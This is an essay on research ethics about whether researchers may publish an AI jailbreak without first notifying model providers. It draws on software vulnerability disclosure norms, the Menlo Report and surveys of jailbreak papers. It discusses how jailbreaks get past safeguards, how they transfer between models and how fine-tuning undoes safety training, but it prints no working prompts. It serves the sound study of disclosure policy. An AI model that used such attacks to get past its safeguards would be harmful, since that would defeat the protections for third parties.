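# Publishing a Jailbreak Without Telling the Provider When Nobody Knows Whether It Has Been Patched

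## The question and the disclosure practice behind it

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its provider has trained or filtered it to refuse. The provider is the company that develops or runs the model. Researchers look for jailbreaks to test the safeguards on deployed models, and many publish what they find. Publication reaches the provider and other researchers, but also anyone who wants the refused help. Security researchers have faced a similar problem with software flaws for decades, and the usual practice is to tell the company first and the public later. AI researchers have not settled how well this practice suits jailbreaks, and it is hardest to apply when nobody knows whether a jailbreak still works.

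In a hypothetical case, a group of researchers tests a new attack in March on models from four providers, and it works on all four. In May the group submits a paper about the attack to a conference without having contacted any of the providers. A reviewer asks whether the attack still works, and the group replies that it does not know, because it has not run the attack since March. The paper is still under review, so the public has not yet seen the attack.

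The ethics of publishing the attack seem to depend on the answer to the reviewer's technical question. Publication would appear to do little harm if the attack no longer works, but if it still works at four companies, every reader gets a working tool. The authors cannot say which is true. The vocabulary of software security makes it easier to discuss what they owed the providers and still owe them.

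### Notice, patches and kinds of disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries. A narrower jailbreak may get past them on only one subject. Neither kind necessarily involves breaking into a computer. Kumari reports in *Explained* that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean a company has lost data, and that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences rather than the technique used.

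Notice is a private report of the attack to a provider before publication. A patch is any change to a model, filter or service that stops the attack from working. The patch status of an attack is whether it still works on a given deployed model on a given date. The authors in the invented case know the patch status for March but not for any later date. To learn today's status, they would have to retest, which means running the attack again on the deployed models. An embargo is the agreed or announced period between notice and publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it lasted a few months under the older norms of software security.

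The standard reference on kinds of disclosure is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which receives reports of software flaws and passes them to the companies concerned. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists five policies, including no disclosure, full disclosure and limited disclosure. Under no disclosure, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private, sometimes because a contract requires it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including a working example of the attack, and the company typically gets less than a day's warning or none. Limited disclosure means publishing some information but withholding the working example or other technical details, so that attackers need longer to build their own version while the company prepares a fix.

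The remaining two policies both involve notifying the company. In what people often call "responsible" disclosure, the finder tells the company that the information will come out on a set date, and the company has to adapt. CERT/CC considers the word "responsible" too vague. It thinks the aim should be to get a fix to users, and that merely informing the company may not be enough. In coordinated disclosure, the finder proposes a date, the two sides negotiate, sometimes through a third party, and they publish together at the agreed time, usually with limited details. If they cannot agree on a date, the finder may end up publishing everything.

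This list involves two separate choices: whether to tell the company first, and how much to publish. A finder can notify the company and later publish every detail, or publish almost nothing without notifying it. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) explicitly withholds its system prompt, test items and example conversations. The term used here for this practice in AI papers is limited publication, which means reporting that an attack exists and what it shows, without the material a reader would need to run it. Limited publication settles how much to publish, but leaves open whether any provider should have been notified.

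### How software security came to its present practice

CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability reports since its founding in 1988. According to its *CVD Guide*, its original charter made it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities and a channel between the experts who worked on them. This was useful because a finder who did not know whom to call could report the flaw to CERT/CC, which could then contact every company whose product contained it.

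Many security researchers still disliked it and objected on Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws openly with full technical detail. In *Vulnerability disclosure*, a personal blog post about the dispute as it stood in 2000, Bassill summarizes their argument that software makers will not fix a flaw unless forced to, and that the people who run the software cannot defend it unless they know about the flaw. One blogger's account is weak evidence of what a whole field thought, but it agrees with CERT/CC's description of the belief behind full disclosure, which is that publication lets customers demand action and choose better products. CERT/CC replies that publishing a flaw before anyone has reviewed or mitigated it leaves the public open to attack.

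Each side had a valid criticism of the other. A company that learns of a flaw privately, with no deadline before publication, can leave it unfixed for years, while a finder who publishes on the day of discovery lets attackers use the flaw before any defence exists.

The deadline made a compromise possible. It gives the company a period when only it and the finder need to know about the flaw, and it lets the finder publish if the company does nothing. It also gives the company a reason to negotiate over dates, since the full details may become public anyway if it refuses every date. The length of the period was never uniform, and CERT/CC says only that it varies greatly between organisations.

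Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the result a hard-won compromise after a long tug-of-war between researchers and companies, in which no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. By 2017 it had official backing in the United States. According to the trade news site CyberScoop, a process run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had already produced a guide to coordinated disclosure, and the Justice Department had produced legal guidelines for companies that wanted a reporting programme, before Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute published its own guide. That guide, CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, notes in its abstract that companies have no monopoly on discovering the flaws in their products. This matters to anyone tempted to stay silent, because someone else may find the same flaw and tell nobody.

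The debate over disclosure is still open. CERT/CC prefers coordinated disclosure as the best balance of the competing interests, but in the same document it reports general disagreement in the security community about the proper way to disclose, with some people holding very strong opinions. Coordinated disclosure is a professional norm with good reasons behind it, so a researcher who departs from it needs to justify doing so, and may be able to.

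Some AI researchers took up the custom early. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic received preliminary results from *Jailbroken*, an academic paper on why safety training fails. But there was no settled system for researchers to join. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, contrast software's established process with AI's largely ad hoc reporting. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, says in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*: "Right now it's a little bit of the Wild West." He describes practices that software security spent decades arguing over, all in use at once: some people post their methods on X, some tell one company about a jailbreak that may affect many, and some keep quiet because they fear a ban or prosecution.

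### Where a jailbreak differs from a software bug

The software compromise works best under four conditions that jailbreaks meet poorly: the bug is in a numbered version of a product, a test can show that it is there, the company responsible can be identified, and the published details lose most of their danger once users have installed the fix.

The word "vulnerability" fits jailbreaks only loosely. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts the CERT/CC definition of a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break a stated or implied security policy. A jailbreak violates a provider's rules about what the model may help with, but it is debatable whether those rules are a security policy. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting system, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by using the broader term "flaw", which covers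 violations of policies on security, safety or other undesirable effects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' reporting policies, treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities differ enough from ordinary software flaws to need their own policies.

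The practical differences matter more than the label, and the most important for the invented case is that an outsider can't keep a fixed version of a hosted model. Someone who reports a bug in release 4.2 of a program can install that release years later and check. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can change the model, or a filter in front of it, without changing the name that users see. The same name can also cover several models and ways of using them. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which has several model families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access channel and user's location to fix a flaw properly, while most reporting systems collect only the model's name. An attack may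 therefore work through one channel and fail through another at the same time. The authors in the invented case have a record of four services as they stood in March, and they may be unable to test them in that state again.

Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a jailbreak has been patched. Models do not always give the same answer to the same input, and Kumari notes that a prompt that fails to get past a safeguard once may succeed when someone repeats or modifies it. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) relays a report from The Register on a widely noticed attack. A Google researcher acknowledged the claim but said that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, did not reproduce the examples in the paper describing the attack. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who co-wrote the paper, answered that some randomness was involved. This account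 is second-hand and does not establish who was right. But an outsider may be unable to tell a patch from a run of bad luck, because an attack that succeeds three times in ten will fail most of the time on an unchanged model. Some software bugs are intermittent too, but an engineer with the source code can often find the faulty lines and confirm that they are gone. A claim that a jailbreak "still works" describes its success rate on a particular date, and a single failed attempt is weak evidence that it has been patched.

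Software flaws spread between products mostly because companies build on the same components, and CERT/CC counts the makers of downstream products among the parties to any disclosure. Those companies can look up whether they use the affected component. With AI models, there may be no component to look up. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that AI failures may transfer between models and systems, so that an attack found on one model also works on another. An affected provider is therefore any provider whose deployed model the attack works on, whether or not the authors tested it. In the invented case, the authors know of four affected providers. There may be more, and those companies cannot find out until somebody tells them or the paper appears. The authors also cannot rely on the providers they notify to warn the others, because Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI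 flaw reports do not share them with other groups by default.

It is also less clear what counts as a fix for a jailbreak than for a software fault. A good software patch removes the fault, but a provider's patch for a jailbreak may block only the exact form that the researchers reported and leave the underlying weakness, so that a small variation gets through. This happens often enough that ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers* criticises the game of whack-a-mole between jailbreaks and patches, and argues that slightly changing an already patched attack contributes very little. Broader defences make jailbreaks less likely to succeed, but a patient attacker can still get through. Kumari cites Anthropic's own tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which classifiers that screen prompts and answers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Providers and critics disagree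 on how much more is feasible. Google holds that fixing such issues takes long-term work across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Until that dispute is settled, an embargo that runs "until the fix" has no obvious end.

Released weights are the extreme case. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. If one of the four models in the invented case were released this way, its provider could improve the next release but could not recall the copies already downloaded. Old software can't be recalled either, but people who run it generally want the fix because the bug endangers them. Someone who wants a model to help with a crime has no reason to replace it with a safer one. With the weights, that person may not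 need a jailbreak at all, since *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* argues that further training can undo the safeguards.

That difference also applies to models whose weights have not been released, and it weakens one of the old arguments for full disclosure. Bugtraq's supporters said that people must know about a flaw to defend themselves. With a jailbreak, the user of the product is often the attacker, and the possible victims are third parties who can't install a fix or switch the product off. A business that has built a service on someone else's model can screen prompts and restrict what the model has access to, but the general public depends almost entirely on the provider. The other old argument, that companies act only under pressure, applies equally to AI.

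### Three questions inside the reviewer's one

A reviewer can fairly ask whether the attack still works, but the conference could not decide what to do with the paper from the answer alone. If the authors retested tomorrow and the attack failed everywhere, they would still have failed to tell four companies about an attack they knew worked in March, and a provider they never tested might still be exposed. If the attack worked everywhere, the conference would still have to decide whether a letter to the providers is enough or whether some of the material should not be published.

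One part of the question is whether the authors owed anyone notice, which depends on what they knew in March and what a provider could have done with the information. Because the paper is not yet public, they can still give notice, though it would be late.

The question is also whom the researchers had a duty to tell. It could be the provider whose model they worked on most, all four providers whose models they tested, every provider the attack might affect, or a coordinator. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that passes a report to all of these providers and manages the embargo.

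The last part of the question is what the paper may contain, which the authors still have to decide even when every provider has had notice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has a framework for rating jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards. As Kumari describes it, the framework uses four factors: what restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone can use the jailbreak, and how easily others can find and reproduce it. The authors can't control what the four models are able to do, but they have a good deal of control over the last two factors, because a reader who gets the prompt from an appendix doesn't have to search for it and needs much less skill to use it.

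## The case for requiring notice before publication

The argument for requiring notice is that it can prevent harm. Publication gives a working attack to people who could not have built it themselves. When a company runs a model on its own machines, only that company can stop the attack from working. Reporting the attack takes the authors little effort. In the invented case, they could have emailed the four providers in March, two months before the paper went to a conference. Authors who publish without giving notice therefore expose other people, without their consent, to a risk that a few emails might have reduced.

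### The argument step by step

A paper adds little for a skilled attacker, who may find the jailbreak without help. The worry is the larger number of people who lack the skill or patience to do so. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working code, and its impact statement says this "may lower the barrier for misuse". An attack described only in prose can therefore become a tool without further work by the paper's authors. *REPRO* (2026), a paper on generating attacks automatically, withholds its full collection of attacks but comes with code that readers can use to make their own.

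If an attack takes no skill to run, knowledge of the method is the main thing an attacker lacks, and a paper that describes the method supplies it. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), a jailbreak paper, argues that hiding its method would give limited protection because anyone who can write a prompt can run the attack, but that person has to learn the method first. This concern is weaker for an attack that already circulates online, since a paper that repeats it tells attackers little.

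The people a jailbreak might harm depend on the provider to protect them, for example by restricting the settings that customers may use. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a report in which its team recommended one such restriction to a researcher at Anthropic, who assured them that the responsible teams had received it. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that enforces the restriction. The team would like to believe its report played a part, but acknowledges that there was already a trend in this direction. Whatever the cause, only Anthropic could have imposed the change on every user of the model. Notice achieves less when a model's weights have been released.

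Reporting a jailbreak to the provider takes little extra work, because a paper on it already has to describe the method, the models and the results. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* sent OpenAI the full technical details, experimental results and prompt templates already produced for the paper.

Delay is the larger drawback. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, describe the competitive pressure on researchers to publish quickly, win tenure and deliver on grants, and observe that these incentives can conflict with ethics. A group that waits may also lose the credit to a rival. But peer review often takes months, and the waiting period can run during it. The researchers in the invented case would have lost almost nothing by writing to the providers in March, since their paper is still not public. Giving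 notice is a greater burden for someone who wants to post a paper online the day it is finished, or for an independent researcher who fears a ban or prosecution.

These claims combine into a rough test. Notice is worth giving when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that a report leads the provider to reduce the harm before readers can use the attack, *H* is the harm this would prevent, and *C* is the burden of reporting and waiting. An attack can pass the test even when *p* is low. If a report takes two working days and one provider in ten acts on it in time, researchers spend twenty working days for each attack that a provider blocks. That is worthwhile if the attack helps people commit fraud, but not if it only makes a chatbot swear. Providers that don't answer lower *p*, but they would have to ignore nearly every report before a serious attack failed the test.

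### The Menlo Report and people outside the study

A cost-benefit test does not explain why researchers should count harm to strangers at all, or why they may not weigh it against the benefit to their own careers. Computing researchers usually look for that explanation in *The Menlo Report* (2012), a set of ethical guidelines whose lead authors were David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the report, which adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American guide to ethics in biomedical and behavioural research, to computer and network research.

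The adaptation was necessary because American rules protect "human subjects", roughly the people a researcher interacts with or collects private information about. Computing research can also harm people the researcher never meets. *The Menlo Report* therefore proposes starting from whether the work could harm humans. For example, a jailbreak study in which researchers type prompts into a model and record the answers may have no human subjects, but someone may later lose their savings to a fraud that the published attack made easier.

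*The Menlo Report* lists respect for persons as one of its four principles. This means treating people as capable of deciding what is in their own interests, normally by asking for their informed consent, and it extends to people who are affected by research without being its targets. Researchers cannot ask the future victims of a jailbreak for consent because nobody knows who they are. The guidelines address a similar difficulty where research has caused harm, for instance through a data breach. If researchers cannot reach everyone affected, they may be able to notify a service provider that has the authority and ability to reduce the harm. Applying this to the publication of a jailbreak goes beyond the original case, but the reasoning still holds because the provider is the only party researchers can reach that is able to protect the people they can't reach.

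Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing the probable benefits of research and minimizing its probable harms. It does not require researchers to eliminate all risk, so it does not rule out jailbreak papers. It does limit what they can count as a benefit, because they have to weigh risks to individuals against benefits to society, and an earlier publication date or an extra citation mainly benefits the researchers. They also have to identify the risks themselves rather than rely on outside reviewers. In the invented case, a reviewer raised the question about the attack after the authors had submitted the paper.

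*The Menlo Report* discusses the publication of security flaws in terms of justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Open publication may help malicious actors more than developers or users in the short term, because attackers may exploit the information faster than anyone else can act on it. Notifying the provider before publication gives it a head start on attackers.

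The remaining principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to check which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. This is a reason to publish as well as to notify. A researcher who told a provider about a serious attack but never made it public would have trouble meeting the requirement to be open.

The case for notice is inferred, fairly directly, from the principles in *The Menlo Report*, since there is no written rule here that authors must contact a company before publishing. The report recommends no particular means of enforcing its principles, and it dates from a decade before chatbots came into wide use.

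### How often researchers say they gave notice

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes language models, follow the ethical norms of software security. They collected 80 peer-reviewed papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research. They searched for "security" together with attack terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", then checked titles and, where necessary, abstracts for relevance. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024. A wider search of citations suggested that the sample covers at least 35 per cent of the security papers at the main ACL venues.

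Researchers recorded whether each of 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure. They checked the introduction, conclusion, ethics and limitations sections and footnotes. If they found nothing, they searched the text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the papers reported coordinated disclosure. Forty-one (51 per cent) did not discuss ethics, and only 37 per cent mentioned that someone might misuse the work.

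A result of zero does not show that all 80 teams kept quiet, because some may have told a company without mentioning it in their papers. Many also attacked models they trained themselves, or older ones such as Google's BERT, where the need for notice is less obvious. Lent and colleagues answer that BERT is still widely used, and that papers on newer proprietary models, including OpenAI's, did not report disclosure either. The sample also includes attacks other than jailbreaks and leaves out preprints, where much of the work on attacks appears. The survey is good evidence that the field had no habit of reporting notice up to 2024, but it doesn't show how many jailbreak authors gave notice.

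In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, since updated with papers from 2026), Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. Nine of these papers used a bypass of a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentions reporting it to the provider. Three papers in the audit describe contacting a provider, but about dangerous capabilities the researchers had observed. Researchers were more careful about their own experiments, with 91 per cent of the papers describing measures to stop the agent from doing damage during testing, such as running it in an isolated environment.

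Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics requirements of six major security conferences and found that four require or encourage coordinated disclosure when it applies. The same four refer to *The Menlo Report* directly or indirectly. All six may reject a paper that doesn't meet their ethics requirements.

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before any publication and state in the paper that they did. For models with released weights, they advise researchers to make their best effort to alert the developer or the platform that hosts the model. They say researchers who cannot complete coordinated disclosure should try to tell other affected parties, decide whether publication is still appropriate, and explain their reasoning in the paper. They also think researchers should release working code when appropriate, because defenders have less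 time than attackers to rebuild an attack from a description.

A head start of 60 to 90 days would matter a great deal in software. Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so it is weak evidence about the average flaw and weaker evidence about jailbreaks. The 60 to 90 day range is also somewhat arbitrary for AI. Lent and colleagues do not derive it from the time a provider needs to fix a model, and they say that some problems would take prohibitively expensive retraining. The range is better read as a reasonable minimum wait than as an estimate of when a patch will be ready.

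They also point out that a researcher can run the same experiment on many more models by buying computing time, but somebody still has to write to each company and deal with the replies. This weakens the claim that reporting takes little effort, though less so in the invented case, where there were four companies to write to.

The disclosure statement in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to follow the norm. The researchers say they told the safety teams of several leading laboratories well before publication and worked with them so that each had at least considered a mitigation by the time the attack became public. They also sent advance copies of the paper to all potentially affected parties, which gave companies a chance to see what the public would learn and prepare for it.

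*Involuntary In-Context Learning* describes a narrower disclosure, made to OpenAI before publication so that the company could develop and deploy mitigations. The team had tested only OpenAI's models and left open whether the attack works on other providers' models, which raises the question of whether telling one provider is enough. Neither statement gives the date of the notice, so readers cannot check whether either team waited 60 days.

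Several other recent papers also report notifying providers. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports notice to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submission, and describes this as following the responsible disclosure norms of the machine learning security community. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports disclosure to providers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports contacting providers before the code was released, but it is unclear whether they were told before the paper was published. These examples show that some research groups manage to give notice and that some of them regard it as expected, but they are too few to show how common notice has become.

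### Notice and permission

Critics of a duty to notify worry that it would give companies a veto, and that research that embarrasses a company would be the easiest to delay. A provider could keep asking for more time, and a researcher who had accepted a duty to cooperate might never publish.

This objection confuses notice with permission. A researcher who must give notice has to send the provider a report and allow a reasonable period to act, but may then publish even if the provider objects.

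*The Menlo Report* makes a similar distinction when it discusses research that involves several service providers. Requiring the same answer from every provider might make useful research impossible, but the report calls it undesirable to proceed with risky research without the "involvement, or at least awareness" of those organisations. Notice makes a company aware of the research even if it refuses to get involved.

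*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) is a practical example of giving notice before publication. The researchers sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, and submitted the paper while the disclosure process was still under way. Other researchers choose to wait for a fix. Lent and colleagues praise a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, who reported a weakness to OpenAI and released their work after the company had responded and mitigated the risk. That was considerate, but requiring it in every case would create the veto that critics fear, since a company could block publication by never fixing the weakness.

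The distinction removes only part of the worry. A company that learns of a paper in advance can threaten its authors, close their accounts or complain to their university before it is published. Naming the publication date in the first message helps prevent stalling, but does little to prevent legal threats. A researcher with good evidence that a particular company would respond in this way has a reason not to notify it. This exception does not cover authors who never considered notifying anyone.

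### Unpaid work for companies

Another objection is that AI companies are rich and should find their own faults. They employ security staff, and some exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. An academic who writes up a jailbreak for a provider does skilled, unpaid work to improve a product the company sells. On this view, authors owe a provider no more than they owe any other reader.

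Researchers who have signed no contract with a provider do not owe it free testing, but they do owe something to the people the attack could hurt. Someone who smells gas in a block of flats phones the gas company to protect the residents, even though the call also helps the company. Researchers who publish a jailbreak have a stronger reason to notify the provider, because publication will add to the danger.

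Authors owe this duty to the public, so they have to do less than the complaint supposes. They need to tell the provider enough to reproduce the attack and act on it, but they do not have to design the patch, test it, join calls with engineers or sign a confidentiality agreement. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* promised to support the four providers while they developed patches, a generous offer that the duty does not require. Authors may also ask for payment, and companies probably should pay for good reports. But authors who refuse to send a report until they are paid leave third parties at risk during the negotiation.

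Researchers who don't notify a provider can also leave that task to someone less free to do it. Lent and colleagues discuss a dilemma from earlier work on security ethics, in which a company's researcher reviews an anonymous manuscript that reveals a severe flaw in the company's software. Telling the employer would protect its users but break the confidentiality of peer review. They suggest that the people who wrote the manuscript could have spared the reviewer this choice by planning coordinated disclosure from the start. The reviewer in the invented case is in a similar position, because he or she knows of an attack that worked on four companies' models in March and must not mention it to any of them.

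## The case that publication without notice can be acceptable

Some researchers who published without notifying the provider have defended the decision in print, and some of their reasons are good. They accept that harm to strangers matters, but argue that reporting the jailbreak would not have prevented any harm in their case or would have been too burdensome.

Under the test *p* × *H* > *C*, someone defending publication without notice can try to show that *H* is close to zero because publication gives attackers nothing they lack, that *p* is close to zero because the provider could not or would not act, or that *C* is unusually high. But most of *C* comes from waiting rather than from sending the report, so several common arguments are good reasons to publish immediately after notifying the provider, but poor reasons not to notify it.

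### An attack that is already known

In *ADVERSA* (March 2026), Owiredu-Ashley reported jailbreaks of models run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without telling any of the three companies before publishing. The paper's stated reason is that the jailbreaks relied on ways of framing a request that earlier research had already described, so there was "no novel technical vulnerability" to report.

This reasoning is partly persuasive, because a provider gains little from hearing about an attack it already knows. But the same ethics statement gives a reason to doubt that the providers knew everything. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the exact prompts, saying they could give "operational uplift" to people who want to misuse the models. If so, the prompts must contain something missing from the earlier research, and it may be new to the providers too.

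The two statements are compatible if one is about a class of attack and the other is about a working instance. A class is a general technique, while an instance is a particular prompt that gets a forbidden answer from a particular model on a particular date. Every security team knows that people choose weak passwords, but a bank would still want to know that a particular weak password opens its payroll system. Similarly, a provider learns from a working instance that its current safeguards fail against a technique it has probably tried to block, and its engineers can run the prompt themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, which also requires somebody to supply the examples.

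A citation to earlier work is therefore not enough to justify publishing without notice on the grounds that the jailbreak is not new. The working prompt must already be public, and the provider must have good reason to know that it works on the current model. An old prompt that starts working again after an update would fail the second condition, since the provider may believe it fixed the problem long ago.

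Even a public prompt can become more dangerous when a paper repeats it. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a paper on the ethics of research on a public archive of papers, says that disclosing or publishing exposed information may draw more attention to it. Similarly, a prompt in an obscure forum will probably attract more users once a paper reports that it works on three leading models.

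Owiredu-Ashley's decision to publish without notice probably did little damage, mainly because the paper leaves out the prompts. Notifying the companies would still have been worthwhile, since it would have taken three messages and could have given them the missing prompts.

### An attack that does not reach deployed models

A better defence is that no provider is affected. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) studied images altered to make a model repeat a phrase chosen by the attacker. This is not strictly a jailbreak, because the model has not refused anything, but it raises the same question about disclosure. Liu and Lao released the images, code and data publicly and contacted no frontier provider (a company that offers the most capable models to the public). In their ethics statement, they explain that they targeted four small models with released weights, that the exact phrase appeared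 in only about 0.2 per cent of answers, and that the attack does not work against deployed frontier systems.

If the factual claim is right, the conclusion follows, because there is no affected provider to notify when an attack works on no deployed model. But the only evidence for the claim is a single attempt, in which Liu and Lao uploaded their strongest image to ChatGPT by hand and the model behind it, GPT-4o, did not repeat the phrase. They kept no transcript. They describe the test as one suggestive negative result and acknowledge that a systematic study of transfer would change their reasoning.

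One failed test establishes little, because an attack that works half the time will also fail half the time. If an attack works on a fraction *s* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. To rule out a success rate of 10 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher needs 29 failures in a row. Liu and Lao have a somewhat better case than this calculation implies, because they chose the image most likely to succeed, and the attack rarely worked even on the small models. But they tested only one product from one company, so their result is little evidence about the others.

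Small models are also deployed, since anyone can build a service on released weights. Liu and Lao acknowledge that their images could make a deployed model similar to Qwen, one of the families they tested, give off-topic answers about 66 per cent of the time. Their ethics statement does not mention contacting the developers of the four small models. The harm here seems minor, so publishing was defensible. If the jailbreak were serious, companies running services on those models would count as affected providers.

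The defence also gives researchers a reason not to test deployed models, because those who never test one never learn that the attack works there and can claim to have no evidence of a danger that needs reporting. It should therefore be available only to people who have made a reasonable effort to find out. A team whose attack requires access to a model's weights, and has repeatedly failed on the main hosted services, has a good reason not to write to those providers. The researchers in the invented case do not have that reason, because their attack worked on all four services.

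### Publication as the disclosure

Some researchers regard peer-reviewed publication as a form of responsible disclosure in itself. They reason that developers, companies that deploy models and other researchers all need to know about a weakness, and publication informs them. Secrecy would leave these groups unaware of a weakness that a determined attacker could find independently.

The argument is strongest for a weakness in a design that many organisations share. Mamba, for example, is an alternative to the more common transformer design for language models. Weights for Mamba models are public, and several companies have used the design in their own models. A flaw in it could affect anyone who runs one of these models, and nobody has a complete list of those people. A private email to the original developers would not reach the other people affected. During an embargo, more organisations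 might choose the design without knowing about the flaw.

Much less of this applies to a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, because only one company can stop the attack and the researcher can usually find a contact address for it. Publishing without telling the company gives it no head start on attackers, and may leave it behind them if its engineers miss the paper among the many that appear every week.

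The argument also gives no reason to avoid contacting developers directly. A researcher can write to the main developers and publish the same afternoon, which helps everyone whom publication alone would help. Some researchers who treat their own paper as the disclosure still encourage others who find flaws using their tools to follow coordinated disclosure.

Researchers may eventually be able to warn many defenders without also telling attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes disclosure centres that would pass each report to organisations subscribed to its subject. Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama model, and government agencies to reports about effects on cybersecurity. Until a service like this covers most of the field, researchers who find a flaw in a widely shared design have a reasonable case for publishing quickly.

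### An attack that other people will find anyway

Maintainers of open-source software argued at length about rediscovery in April and May 2026. They were receiving many reports from people who used language models to search code for flaws. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a language model had found, in which case there would be little point in keeping it under embargo.

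Other maintainers had seen different people report the same flaw. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat replied that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue while it was under embargo. Greg KH, who works on the kernel of the Linux operating system, said that duplicates arrived within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that maintainers should assume flaws found with language models are already public, because a malicious user of the same tool would not report them. He added that keeping a flaw secret takes work and can delay the patch.

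These are busy maintainers' impressions of reports from people who want the flaws fixed. Nobody in the discussion knew how many attackers had found the same flaws. Bagnall's estimate also implies that about two thirds of valid bugs were reported only once.

Stanley collected several objections from colleagues the next day. They told him that new data takes about six months to reach public models, longer than the 90-day maximum embargo his projects use. They also said that public models are slow and expensive, so the claim that someone else could find a flaw with the same model may mean only that someone with enough time and money can find anything. Greg Dahlman distinguished a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer from one that a company spends tens of thousands of dollars to find. Willy Tarreau, another maintainer, thought determination mattered more than the strength of the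 model, because an attacker can run a small model several times.

It is uncertain how far this applies to jailbreaks. Two people who run the same automated tool against the same chatbot may well find similar prompts, but someone else is less likely to think of a prompt that depends on an unusual idea. The maintainers' figures are for flaws in code, so they don't give rates for jailbreaks.

Suppose, though, that each week there is a 10 per cent chance that some attacker independently finds a given jailbreak. The chance that no attacker has found it is 81 per cent after two weeks but only 28 per cent after twelve, which greatly weakens the case for a long embargo. The same risk makes notice more urgent, because attackers may already be exploiting the provider's model. Publication still adds some danger, since a paper reaches people who would never have searched for the attack themselves.

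The Linux kernel's maintainers reached a similar conclusion. In *Documentation*, an exchange about the kernel's rules for reporting bugs, Tarreau (2026) quotes a proposal from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, to treat any security bug found by AI as public. Under the guidance Tarreau then drafted, people who used AI to find a bug should treat it as public because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". But they should not publicly share a reproducer, a working example that triggers the bug. They should mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. Linux 7.1 includes the new guidance, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

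Someone who follows this guidance gives up the embargo but still informs the maintainers and withholds the working example. This is very different from publishing a jailbreak with its prompts and leaving the provider to find the paper.

Open-source projects also have a reason to publish quickly that does not apply to hosted models. Stanley favours public reports partly because more people can then help with the fix, and Tarreau can merge and release a fix himself, leaving unnecessary details out of the public description. Readers of a jailbreak paper cannot repair a company's chatbot. For the same reason, the kernel's short embargoes are a poor model for jailbreak disclosure. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page allows a delay of up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but the period starts only when a robust fix exists.

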